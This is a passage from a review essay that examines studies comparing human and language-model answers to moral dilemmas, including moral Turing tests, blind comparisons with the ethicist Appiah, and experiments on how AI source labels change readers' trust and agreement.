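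For non-moral scenarios, this probably explains less than a third of the gap. For personal dilemmas, the effect is reversed because raters preferred the model's texts. A 10-point preference would produce a 4.2-point gap in favour of texts that raters called AI. For davinci-003, this preference may have cancelled out a modest tendency for raters to attribute answers they agreed with to humans, leaving a gap near zero.

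Research on political bots, automated accounts that post on social media, gives better evidence that opinions can affect guesses. In *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse*, Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz (2023) showed Democrats and Republicans the same tweets and asked them to rate each from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot). Republicans rated the liberal tweets as more bot-like than Democrats did (an average of 3.69 against 3.17), and Democrats rated the conservative tweets as more bot-like than Republicans did (4.39 against 3.82). Because the tweets were the same, differences in style cannot explain why the groups' guesses differed.

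In a second study, half the tweets came from Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose accounts the researchers treated as bots, and half from ordinary users. Participants could tell the two apart to some extent, but the partisan difference was about equally large for both. *Not our kind of crowd!* (2025) reports a similar result from a later experiment, in which 619 people sorted profiles into humans and bots and partisan leanings explained systematic errors.

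Participants may have relied on a belief about which party uses more bots, rather than on their dislike of a particular tweet. The result was also one-sided in the first study, where Republicans didn't rate liberal tweets as significantly more bot-like than conservative ones. In another experiment, Schweitzer and colleagues found that thinking a bot wrote a tweet can make people distrust it, so people's reaction to a tweet and their guess about who wrote it may each affect the other.

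Something similar happens outside politics. Morgenstern and colleagues collected 74 surveys asking high-school and university students in Vermont what makes writing seem AI-generated. Many answers were about style, but some were about content, including opinions the students thought no real person would hold. The students also read an exchange about the ethics of ghosting, or cutting off contact without explanation. One person says it is never acceptable, another replies that some situations are more complicated, and the first answers, "this feels very chatgpt". Some students took this as a dismissal of the other person's position rather than a remark about the writing.

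The survey is small, and the researchers didn't test whether the students could identify AI writing. But if people sometimes say "AI" to express disapproval, we would expect them to disagree more with texts they call AI, even if the guess never influences their opinion.

Garcia and colleagues' data cannot repeat the comparison in the tweet experiments, because no two of their raters read the same text.

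### The ingroup explanation

Garcia and colleagues attribute the gap to ingroup bias, the tendency to favour members of one's own group. In "minimal group" experiments, people favour their group even when the division is arbitrary. So dividing authors into humans and AIs might be enough to make raters favour the humans, even if they don't think of an AI as a social being. Stories about machines replacing people could strengthen the bias. Garcia and colleagues also expect the bias to be stronger in moral matters, because favouritism grows when core values are at stake and because people tend to reject the idea that an AI can be a moral agent.

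This explanation fits either order of events. A rater might decide that an AI wrote a text and then judge it more harshly. Or she might like the text first, feel uncomfortable about preferring an AI's moral judgment, and persuade herself that a person wrote it. Garcia and colleagues suggest the second process when they say that cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes, may lead people to misattribute texts. Opinion would then influence the guess, as it did in the invented example, although the rater there was only looking for clues and had no wish to deny an AI the credit. The bonus counts slightly against the motivated version, because raters lost five cents whenever they wrongly credited a model's text to a human, but that is a small deterrent.

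If group bias is stronger in moral matters, the gap should be larger in moral dilemmas than in non-moral scenarios. The published gap is instead largest in non-moral scenarios (0.67), followed by personal dilemmas (0.50) and impersonal ones (0.31). A rough correction for raters' ability to tell the texts apart would lower the non-moral gap and raise the personal one, perhaps enough to put personal dilemmas first. But the gap would probably still be smaller in impersonal dilemmas than in non-moral scenarios, such as choices about buses and coupons, which the ingroup explanation does not predict.

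Studies in other fields found quite different links between who raters thought wrote a text and how they rated it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental-health clinicians rated psychological advice from experts and an AI. They guessed the author at about chance level but gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. Since they guessed so poorly, the higher ratings probably don't reflect an ability to tell the sources apart. The study attributes the result to trust in human expertise. The clinicians may also have assumed that the answers they thought were better came from an expert.

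In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), participants' beliefs about who wrote the text made almost no difference to how credible they found it. An AI had generated all the dialogues, but 28% of participants thought they were reading a conversation between humans. Those participants gave the content an average credibility rating of 4.18, compared with 4.11 from those who recognised the AI and 4.10 from those who were unsure.

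The link even went the other way in a debating experiment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question online with either another person or GPT-4. Afterwards, participants said how much they agreed with the proposition and whether they thought their opponent was an AI. Those who thought they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's position, with 37% higher odds of greater agreement (95% confidence interval 3% to 83%).

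Salvi and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation and suggest that the cause could run either way. People may find it easier to concede a debate when they think no human is there to see it, or they may have concluded that an opponent who argued so well must be an AI.

All these results are easier to explain if people expect an AI to write differently in each setting than if they have a general bias against AI authors, although the tasks and measures differ too much to be sure. Readers might suspect an AI when they see a strong argument in a debate, or an answer to a moral dilemma that seems cold or plainly wrong.

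Raters' agreement with a text differed depending on whether they thought a human or an AI wrote it. Garcia and colleagues consider this gap the finding most likely to hold for newer models, because they think it depends on group membership and not on any property of the model. If the gap instead comes from people's expectations about what an AI would say, it could shrink or reverse as people get used to fluent and persuasive chatbots, even if their feelings about AI stay the same.

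### Rewriting the model's answers to look human

In a third experiment, Garcia and colleagues tried to make the model's texts harder to recognise. They had davinci-003 rewrite each of davinci-002's justifications in simple language, as one sentence or two very short ones, with fewer than 120 characters and an occasional spelling mistake. They also told it to keep the meaning and imitate the length and phrasing of three randomly chosen human justifications. The output contained too many typos, so the researchers corrected about a fifth of them. The finished texts did not differ significantly from the human ones in length or number of typos. Another 77 people then rated 46 texts each.

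Raters' accuracy at identifying the source fell below 60% but stayed above chance. They no longer preferred the model's answers in personal dilemmas, and the data fit the hypothesis of no difference by actual source about five times as well as the hypothesis of a difference. Garcia and colleagues take this as a sign that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable people find a moral judgment.

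But davinci-002's original texts had no significant advantage that rewriting could have removed. The researchers found a significant difference among the three sets of texts, but one of those sets was davinci-003's original answers, which were not rewritten. They report no direct test of the original davinci-002 texts against the rewritten ones.

The rewriting may also have removed content along with style. A limit of 120 characters leaves room for about 20 words, so a text that gave three reasons might have kept only one. Raters who had liked the originals could have liked the rewritten texts less because they gave fewer reasons, rather than because they were less polished.

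The gap by believed source remained in personal dilemmas, with an effect size of 0.40. The published test statistics put the gap for the original texts at about 0.60 on the same scale. The reported effect size for the original texts was 0.84, but that figure appears to be on a different scale. In a direct comparison, the difference between the groups just missed statistical significance, with a Bayes factor of 1.05, so the data fit a smaller gap and an unchanged one almost equally well. In the other two kinds of scenario, the gap did not differ significantly among the three sets.

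Raters' ability to tell the texts apart can explain little or none of the remaining gap by believed source. Their accuracy was below 60%, so the factor 2*a* − 1 is below 0.2, and even a 10-point preference by actual source would add less than two points to the gap. In personal dilemmas, raters no longer had a detectable preference by actual source.

This test rules out neither ingroup bias nor reverse inference. Raters still believed that an AI had written some of the texts, so a bias against AI authors could still have lowered their agreement. But people who can no longer use length and typos to guess the author might also rely more on whether they agree, which would preserve the gap or widen it. Awkward wording may also have made some of the original texts both less convincing and more machine-like. In that case the gap should have shrunk after the rewriting, and it may have.

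A better test of reverse inference would ask people for their own verdict on each dilemma before they see any answers, then have people with opposite verdicts read the same text. If people on both sides were more likely to say AI wrote the text when it contradicted their verdict, their opinions would be influencing their guesses about the source. To test whether beliefs about the source influence agreement, researchers have to control those beliefs, for instance by assigning source labels at random.

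## Blind comparisons of human and model answers

Garcia and colleagues' raters were guessing who wrote each text while they judged it, so their ideas about AI could have affected their ratings. Other researchers tried to prevent this by not mentioning a model until the ratings were finished or by mixing the texts without labels. In most of these blind comparisons, raters liked the model's answers at least as much as the human ones. The size of the advantage varied with the scenarios and with whether raters had to choose between two texts. How to interpret it depends on who wrote the human answers.

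### GPT-4 against the best student answers

Aharoni and colleagues asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why ten acts were or were not wrong. Two trained raters picked the best answer for each scenario. Eligible answers had to be at least 150 characters long and give a moral reason, and the raters also scored each answer's quality and how much they agreed with it. For GPT-4, the researchers used the first answer it gave.

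Although the chosen answers were only a few sentences written by beginners, the best of 68 sets a much higher standard than a typical student's answer. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 68 will be about 2.4 standard deviations above average. The trained raters may have valued different things from the people who later compared the texts, but even if the two groups' opinions had a correlation of only 0.5 (an invented figure), the chosen answers would still be about 1.2 standard deviations above average.

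The researchers also made the texts look more alike. They corrected the grammar and removed phrases such as "In my opinion", which began almost all of GPT-4's answers. GPT-4's first attempts were much longer than the students' answers, so the researchers set a limit of 600 characters. The final texts averaged 405 characters for GPT-4 and 324 for the students, so GPT-4's were still about 25% longer. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's advantage to style.

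A sample of 286 US adults, recruited to resemble the population in age, gender and ethnicity, then read the ten pairs side by side. They answered ten questions about each pair, such as which response they agreed with more and which author seemed the better person. Choosing GPT-4 counted as −1, choosing the student as +1 and "no preference" as 0. Each rater's score on a question was the sum over the ten pairs, from −10 to +10, so a negative score meant they had chosen GPT-4 more often than the student.

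| Quality | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | −2.96 | −3 |
| More rational | −2.40 | −2 |
| Agreed with more | −2.10 | −2 |
| More trustworthy | −1.54 | −1 |
| More virtuous | −1.17 | −1 |
| Fairer | −1.12 | −1 |
| Better person | −1.08 | −1 |
| Less emotional | −0.34 | 0 |
| Less biased | −0.21 | 0 |
| More compassionate | 0.01 | 0 |

The first seven differences are statistically significant after a correction for testing ten questions, but the last three are not. Compassion scores averaged zero but varied between raters, with a standard deviation of 2.85. Many raters picked one source two or three times more often than the other, and these leanings cancelled out in the average, though random choices would produce about as much spread.

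Aharoni and colleagues averaged each rater's ten scores into a measure of overall quality, which had a median of −1.40. A rater with that score who never answered "no preference" would have chosen GPT-4 in 5.7 pairs out of ten and the student in 4.3. This preference is modest, even though the published effect size (*r* = 0.64) counts as large. The effect size mainly reflects how consistently raters leaned towards GPT-4 rather than how strongly.

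Before mentioning a computer, the researchers asked participants who they thought had written the answers. Participants could choose high school students, undergraduates or graduate students in philosophy, or name another source. More than half chose undergraduates, and only seven people named an AI. The participants had used chatbots very little in the previous month, so they may not have thought of an AI.

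Researchers would now find it harder to keep raters from suspecting that a text came from a model. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, truthfully told some participants that they would chat with another person, but only 64% believed afterwards that they had. If a third of raters suspect a machine even when told otherwise, researchers can no longer assume that raters will judge an unlabelled text as a human's.

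### Picking out the computer afterwards

After the ratings, Aharoni and colleagues told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. Participants were right 71% of the time on average, though the researchers had predicted they would do no better than chance. 80% of participants got more than half the pairs right. GPT-4 therefore failed the original moral Turing test, although it had passed the comparative version. Accuracy ranged from 58% for a scenario about setting a fire to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a shop.

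Garcia and colleagues' raters were also right 71% of the time in the davinci-003 set, but they saw one text at a time, which is harder than comparing two texts and picking the one that seems more like a machine's. Under the usual statistical assumptions for such tasks, someone who is right about 71% of pairs would be right about 65% of single texts. GPT-4's answers were therefore probably a little harder to recognise than davinci-003's, perhaps partly because Aharoni and colleagues had corrected the students' grammar.

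When asked how the computer's answers differed, 70% of participants mentioned word choice, 70% length, 58% how emotional the explanation was, and 48% how rational it was. Participants gave these reasons after learning about the chatbot, so they may not have relied on them when guessing. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers by their higher quality. If so, participants should have identified the computer more often in the pairs where they had preferred its answer.

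The same participants had little enthusiasm for moral advice from a machine, even though most had just preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to the students' without knowing the source. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 2.38 for willingness to consider asking an AI for moral advice and 2.62 for the chance that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence.

### Serious wrongs and bad manners

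Five of the ten scenarios described moral transgressions, including an armed robbery and someone shooting a dog. The other five described breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. Aharoni and colleagues scored each group of five from −5 to +5. They report medians of "−90" for moral transgressions and "−40" for conventional ones, both outside that range.

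The medians are almost certainly missing their decimal points and should be −0.90 and −0.40. These add up to −1.30, close to the overall median of −1.40. The same error would explain why the article gives the average for bias as "−21" on a scale that stops at −10. With this correction, the typical rater leaned towards GPT-4 by nearly one pair out of the five for moral transgressions and by less than half a pair for conventional ones. The difference is statistically significant (*r* = 0.35), but it comes from an exploratory analysis of only five scenarios of each kind, so one or two unusually good or bad student answers could account for much of it.

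This result partly agrees with the one for Greene's categories. In both studies, the model did better when the scenario involved serious harm than when little was at stake. Garcia and colleagues' raters agreed more with model texts on personal dilemmas and with human texts on non-moral choices, such as those about buses and coupons. Aharoni and colleagues' raters, however, still leaned slightly towards GPT-4 on questions of manners.

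The two results don't necessarily conflict. Explaining why a T-shirt is wrong for a funeral requires giving reasons for a social rule, while choosing a bus mostly requires practical sense. GPT-4 was also more capable than either model Garcia and colleagues used. And the ten scenarios can't confirm that there is no gap in impersonal dilemmas, because raters didn't have to weigh one serious harm against another in any of them.

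GPT-4's advantage on the moral transgressions is also harder to attribute to its verdicts. In the armed robbery pair, for example, the student and GPT-4 gave the same verdict. If the other moral pairs were similar, GPT-4's advantage is better evidence that readers like a model's moral explanations than Garcia and colleagues' result is, although the acts involved need little explaining.

Verdicts may matter more for conventional transgressions, because people disagree about whether, for example, it is wrong for a man to wear a skirt to the office. Suppose raters choose GPT-4's text 60% of the time when both texts reach the same verdict. If the verdicts differ, and raters are evenly split and each choose the text that matches their own view, they will choose GPT-4's text only 50% of the time, even if its reasons are just as good. Raters might also care less about breaches of etiquette and answer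 "no preference" more often. Aharoni and colleagues suggest another explanation, that GPT-4 may have justified its answers about moral transgressions more impartially and with more nuance than the students did.

### A newspaper ethicist as the opponent

Two other teams compared models with an expert, the New York University philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*.

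*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared models with both ordinary people and the ethicist Appiah. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes the preprint's two experiments. In the first, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other participants. The raters found the model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them slightly more often.

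In the second experiment, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated the advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. As with GPT-4, participants could often tell which texts came from the AI. In the preprint's title, GPT-4o "outperforms" the ethicist, but in the published title it "rivals" him in "perceived" expertise. The new wording fits the evidence better, because the ratings measure readers' impressions of the advice, not whether it was right.

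Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data extended past the publication of some of the columns, so the model might have been trained on Appiah's replies. Copying his points would be more likely to produce a tie than a win, but the model could have added to them. For their own pilot study, in September and October 2023, they chose 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that raters would not simply be choosing between two styles. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers, said that by "looking over his shoulder" GPT-4 had learned to pretend to be Appiah. The example makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes the advice less like what people get from a chatbot. It may have taught the model something about how Appiah reasons as well as how he writes.

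The pilot had three panels of raters: 100 people from Prolific, 69 business students at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and 18 ethics experts (academics and clergy), 17 of whom responded. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two tasks. Some saw one piece of advice for each dilemma and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. Others saw both pieces and had to choose the more useful one. Neither group knew which advice came from the AI.

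People rated GPT-4's advice 0.11 points higher than Appiah's (*d* = 0.08), not a significant difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 points in Appiah's favour to 0.48 in GPT-4's, so a small advantage for either is possible. But people who had to choose picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts gave the advice an average rating of just under five, and 37% of their ratings were a six or a seven.

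| Panel | Chose GPT-4's advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 57% | 50% to 64% |
| Prolific | 59.6% | 53% to 67% |
| Business students | 51.3% | 43% to 60% |
| Ethics experts | 55.5% | 34% to 75% |

(The intervals are conversions of the published regression estimates into percentages.)

Only the Prolific panel and the full sample show a significant preference for GPT-4. The business students split almost evenly. Just 11 experts made choices, so their result is compatible with anything from a strong preference for GPT-4 to a clear preference for Appiah. The intervals overlap too much to conclude that laypeople like GPT-4's advice more than experts do.

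In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that people who read quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah has thought about for a long time. He sees no reason to consider the average opinion of online workers more reliable than Appiah's. This is a good objection to any claim that GPT-4o gives better moral advice, but not to the finding that ordinary readers prefer its advice. Expert raters could help answer Marcus's objection, but 11 are too few.

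Terwiesch raises the related problem that a persuasive writer can convince people that the advice is good. Matching the style removes obvious differences between the answers, but a fluent argument for poor advice may still impress readers.

### How a tie becomes a preference

People rated the two sources equally useful but chose the AI's advice 57% of the time. Chance could explain this discrepancy, since different people did the two tasks and the interval for the choices only just excludes 50%. In the blind condition of the team's later main experiment, 212 other people chose GPT-4's advice 54% of the time, so the pilot's figure may be slightly high.

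The two results could both be accurate. Each person in the rating task saw only one piece of advice per dilemma. Some people give high ratings to everything, and some dilemmas are easier to give useful advice about. These differences spread out the ratings and make a small gap between the sources hard to see. They matter much less when one person compares two answers to the same dilemma, because the person's generosity and the dilemma's difficulty affect both answers.

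A simple model shows how much this could matter. Assume that people choose whichever text gives them the better impression, and that these impressions follow a bell curve. If the averages for the two sources differ by *d* standard deviations, and people's impressions of the two texts have a correlation of *ρ*, then:

share choosing the better-liked source = Φ(*d* / √(2(1 − *ρ*)))

Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With the pilot's *d* of 0.08, people would choose GPT-4's answer 52% of the time if the correlation were 0, 53% if it were 0.5, and 57% if it were 0.9. A correlation of 0.9 is very high, so a mixture of chance and a small real preference is more likely than this explanation alone. A difference too small to notice on a seven-point scale can still produce a visible majority.

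The scale can also hide small differences. Someone who finds one piece of advice slightly more useful than another may still give both a five, but in a forced choice they have to pick one.

### What changes with the human writer

The human writers ranged from people recruited online to a professional philosopher, and they differed in more than expertise. Appiah had time to prepare his answers for publication, while the students wrote a few sentences for a course. The studies also used different models, raters and questions, so a model's larger advantage in one study might have nothing to do with who wrote the human answers.

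*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about expertise. The same pool of raters compared answers from laypeople, professional philosophers and six models to the same scenarios. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every writer had to list the morally relevant features of a scenario, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Raters saw two answers at a time and chose the better one on each of these five tasks. The questions put to raters called all the writers "participants".

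In their first experiment, which did not include philosophers, the researchers took 12 scenarios from existing datasets and, for each one, selected the best answer from four to six laypeople. None of the six models did significantly worse than these answers on any task, and most did better on at least two. The advantages were modest. GPT-4o had the largest advantage at identifying the relevant features, and the estimates imply that raters would choose its answer over the layperson's about 58% of the time.

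Kilov and colleagues suspected these scenarios made the task too easy, because published scenarios tend to mention only what matters and the models may have been trained on them. For a second experiment, they wrote 12 new scenarios from unpublished stories, leaving in irrelevant details and removing morally loaded words. On these scenarios, three of the models did significantly worse than laypeople at identifying the relevant features. Raters would choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer over a layperson's only about 41% of the time. None of the models differed significantly from laypeople in how well they gave reasons or reached conclusions.

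So the way a scenario is written may matter as much as its subject. Greene's dilemmas and Aharoni and colleagues' transgressions both tell the reader what is at stake, which may favour models that explain well but are worse at identifying what is important. The two experiments also used different laypeople and raters, and most raters lived in North America in the first experiment and in the United Kingdom in the second. These differences could explain some of the reversal.

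The philosophers did no better than laypeople on any of the tasks. This suggests that experts' answers are not necessarily harder for a model to beat than laypeople's when ordinary people do the rating. But the researchers again picked the best answer to each scenario, choosing from about five or six by laypeople and only three by philosophers. The larger choice would have helped the laypeople. The philosophers may also have reasoned better in ways that the raters did not notice or value, as Marcus would expect.

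Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, used raters with more training. From 2023 to 2025, a panel of philosophy scholars and students in China rated unlabelled answers by 11 philosophy PhDs and professors and by a current OpenAI model on a scale from 1 to 5. The panel began with 16 members and lost four. The panellists wrote the questions, aiming to expose the difference between a person and an AI.

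| Year | Model | Model's average | Philosophers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

The same 11 people wrote the human answers every year, yet their average rating rose by nearly half a point. The questions may have become easier or the raters more generous, so probably only part of the models' improvement is real. Comparing ratings within each year is more useful, and by that measure the model went from 0.60 points behind the philosophers to 0.44 ahead.

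In 2025, GPT-4.5 scored higher on all six qualities, including philosophical depth (4.1 against 3.7) and originality (3.8 against 3.6). Yet in interviews, the same panel said that AI lacked originality and deep understanding. Like Aharoni and colleagues' participants, the panel thought less of AI in general than of its texts. The panel was small and the questions covered philosophy in general, so this is only indirect evidence about moral dilemmas.

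Put side by side, the blind comparisons don't show a steady fall in the model's advantage as the human writers become more expert.

| Study | Model | Human writers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillion and colleagues, first experiment | GPT-3.5-turbo | Ordinary US adults | Model slightly ahead |
| Aharoni and colleagues | GPT-4 | Best of 68 undergraduates | Model ahead on seven of ten qualities |
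| Kilov and colleagues, published scenarios | Six models | Laypeople, best answers | Models equal or ahead |
| Kilov and colleagues, new scenarios | Six models | Laypeople, best answers | Three models behind at identifying what matters |
| Meincke and colleagues, pilot | GPT-4 | Appiah | Equal ratings; 57% chose the model |
| Dillion and colleagues, second experiment | GPT-4o | Appiah | Model ahead except on nuance |
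| Meng and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Philosophy PhDs and professors | Model ahead on all six qualities |

Better models may have offset the stronger human answers they were compared with. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare one model's answers with those of students, laypeople and experts on the same dilemmas, without selecting the best human answers.

### Evidence on newer models

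The most recent models in these blind comparisons, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025. Studies of later models cover somewhat different questions.

Maier and colleagues had participants discuss with an adviser how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, then rate the adviser. The AI adviser was GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, and participants were told whether they were talking to an AI or a person. They still rated the AI as more rational (*d* = 0.98) and more trustworthy (*d* = 0.92) than the human advisers, and both differences are large by the usual standards.

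The human advisers were other Prolific participants with no special expertise. They wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, while the AI wrote 525. Advisers who write more can offer more facts and reasons, and may seem to be trying harder. The AI also shared facts about the charity and explained its recommendations more often. The comparison reflects what people would get from a chatbot and from a stranger online, but it can't show whether they would prefer the AI's advice to human advice of similar length and care.

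In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) dispute the pessimistic view of models' moral reasoning. Lazar also worked on the experiments in which some models did worse than laypeople on new scenarios. Philosophers had listed what a good analysis of various dilemmas should contain, and Zhu and Lazar asked models to do the same. The lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points.

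Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86%. If it can do about as well as models released years later, the test may mostly measure whether a model can list many relevant considerations. A language model scored the answers, so the results can't show whether human readers would prefer the newer models' answers.

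## Experiments that tell raters who wrote the advice

People who ask a chatbot for moral advice usually know they are talking to a machine. Blind comparisons hide the source so that raters judge only the text. Other researchers add a source label, which attributes the text to a human or an AI. In their experiments, an AI label usually lowers ratings by a small or moderate amount. People are much more reluctant to choose an AI adviser in advance than to choose its advice after reading it. Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for preferring a human's advice even when an algorithm's is as good or better.

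### Why researchers assign labels at random

Garcia and colleagues' raters agreed less with texts they thought an AI had written, but they may have guessed "AI" because they disagreed. *Disagree?* (2021) reports that some Twitter users guess this way when they try to spot bots.

Assigning the labels at random rules this out. Suppose 60% of people would agree with a text whoever they were told wrote it. If a coin flip decides which label each person sees, the label can't depend on anyone's opinion, so about 60% of each group should agree. If instead 60% agree under the human label and only 50% under the AI label, the label caused the difference, unless it arose by chance.

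These experiments only work if people believe the label. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), everyone debated a chatbot, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a human, and excluded 87 who doubted it. If doubters are also harder to persuade, excluding them makes the human label look more effective than it is, because the group told it was talking to an AI still includes people like them. To check for this, the researchers compared the people they had excluded with those they had kept.

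Experiments that compare an AI label with a human label need a third group that sees no label. Without it, researchers can't tell whether people rated a text lower because they were told an AI wrote it or higher because they were told a human did.

### Choosing an adviser and choosing a text

After their pilot study, Meincke and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 642 people from Prolific. It was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions and showed them five of the same 20 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*.

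| Condition | People | Question | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice shown | 219 | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT? | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Both texts, true labels | 211 | Which piece of advice is more useful to the reader? | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Both texts, no labels | 212 | Which piece of advice is more useful to the reader? | 46.3% | 53.7% |

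The human's share was 19.4 percentage points lower with labelled advice than with no advice, and it fell by another 6.9 points when the researchers hid the labels. The odds of choosing the AI were 2.62 times as high with labelled advice as with no advice (95% confidence interval 2.05 to 3.35, *p* < .001), and 1.38 times as high without labels as with them (1.10 to 1.73, *p* = .005).

Meincke and colleagues conclude that people become less averse to the AI once they see how good its advice is. But the groups also answered different questions. Participants who saw no advice said whom they would rather ask, while those who saw advice said which text was more useful. Someone can think GPT-4 wrote the better answer and still prefer to ask a person, perhaps because a person can be held responsible for the advice.

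Suppose 70% of people would rather ask a human, and reading the advice doesn't change anyone's preference. If 53% find the human's text more useful, the two conditions will differ by 17 points even though nobody has become less averse to AI. The registered plan had worded the question differently, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change may account for some of the drop. They could measure how much by having people read several labelled pairs and then asking whom they would consult about a new dilemma.

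The 6.9-point difference is better evidence, because both groups read the same texts and answered the same question, with only the labels differing. The confidence interval corresponds to roughly 2 to 13 points, so the effect is probably real but could be very small. Even with labels, participants did not significantly favour either source.

The 46.3% in the unlabelled condition is better understood as a baseline for how much people liked the human's text, and the 6.9 points as the effect of the labels. Meincke and colleagues describe the 46.3% as a further reduction in algorithm aversion, but people can't be averse to an author they don't know about.

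Participants also rated each text's usefulness from 1 to 7. With labels, they rated the human's advice 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's. Without labels, they rated GPT-4's 0.11 points higher, which was not a significant difference. The published estimates imply these averages:

| Advice | With labels | Without labels | Change due to labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert's | 5.18 | 4.94 | +0.24 |
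| GPT-4's | 4.90 | 5.05 | −0.15 |

The labels may therefore have raised the human's ratings more than they lowered GPT-4's. This is only tentative, because the fall in GPT-4's ratings is not statistically significant by itself. But it fits earlier research on advertisements, cited by Garcia and colleagues, in which revealing the source narrowed the AI's lead without lowering the ratings of its texts.

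Readers can't fully check ethical advice, so they may reasonably prefer advice labelled as an expert's and take the expert's name as evidence that it is sound. Meincke and colleagues write that people discount the advice only because an AI generated it, but their labels contrasted an expert with a machine, so respect for expertise could explain part of the effect.

### The same advice from ChatGPT or an online worker

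In *Me vs. the machine?*, Osborne and Bailey (2025) showed 527 people the same paragraph, which ChatGPT had written for a friend who finds it hard to be authentic when dating. They told half of the participants that ChatGPT wrote it and the other half that another Prolific worker did. This avoided the problem of expertise, because an anonymous worker has no special authority. Participants still rated the paragraph lower when they thought ChatGPT wrote it.

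| Rating (1 to 7) | Labelled as ChatGPT's | Labelled as a worker's | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 5.02 | 5.78 | 0.59 |
| Effective | 5.30 | 5.85 | 0.45 |
| Would recommend it | 5.32 | 5.72 | 0.33 |
| High quality | 5.41 | 5.74 | 0.30 |

The largest difference is for authenticity, which the researchers measured by asking whether the advice was "authentic" and "genuine". Some people may think that a machine can't give genuine advice, however good the words are, but that belief is a harder way to explain the difference in quality ratings. All the averages under the ChatGPT label are still above 5, so participants rated the advice lower without rejecting it.

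The experiment used one paragraph about one problem, which was not a moral one. Osborne and Bailey chose the problem because of an earlier survey, in which 283 people used a slider to show whether they would rather get advice from an AI (0) or a human (100). The survey covered ten topics: technology, cooking, travel, entertainment, finance, health, law, careers, personal development and relationships. None of these is a moral topic as such, although a question about law or relationships can raise moral issues.

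The preference for humans varied by topic. The average was 46 for technology, a slight preference for AI, and 81 for dating and relationships. But these answers show whom people would ask, as in the first condition of Meincke and colleagues' experiment. They don't show whether a label changes people's opinion of relationship advice more than their opinion of technology advice.

### Trust in moral advisers

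An AI label has also lowered trust in advisers who judge classic moral dilemmas. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, told about half of their participants that the advisers were human experts and the rest that they were AI systems. The researchers wrote the advice themselves rather than taking it from a model, and it was the same under both labels.

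In the first study, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom each read two dilemmas. In one, the adviser had to judge whether to use someone's death as a means of saving others, for example by smothering a baby so that soldiers would not find people in hiding. In the other, the death was a side effect of saving others, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a room with several patients into a room with one. One adviser recommended the sacrifice, appealing to the greater good, and the other rejected it, arguing that killing is wrong.

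Participants trusted the AI advisers less, were less willing to rely on them on other issues, and assigned more blame to anyone who followed their advice. The published test statistics imply that the AI label lowered trust by about 0.4 standard deviations and willingness by about 0.5, and raised blame by about 0.2. A second study with 1,030 people gave almost the same figures. Trust in the AI advisers still tended to be above the midpoint of the scale.

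*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study in which people faced a military dilemma with a robot or a human adviser, reports why some participants distrusted the robot. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others thought the robot might have good information but did not trust its moral reasoning, even when its advice matched their own view. However, people can still be persuaded by an adviser they trust less.

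#### Utilitarian advisers

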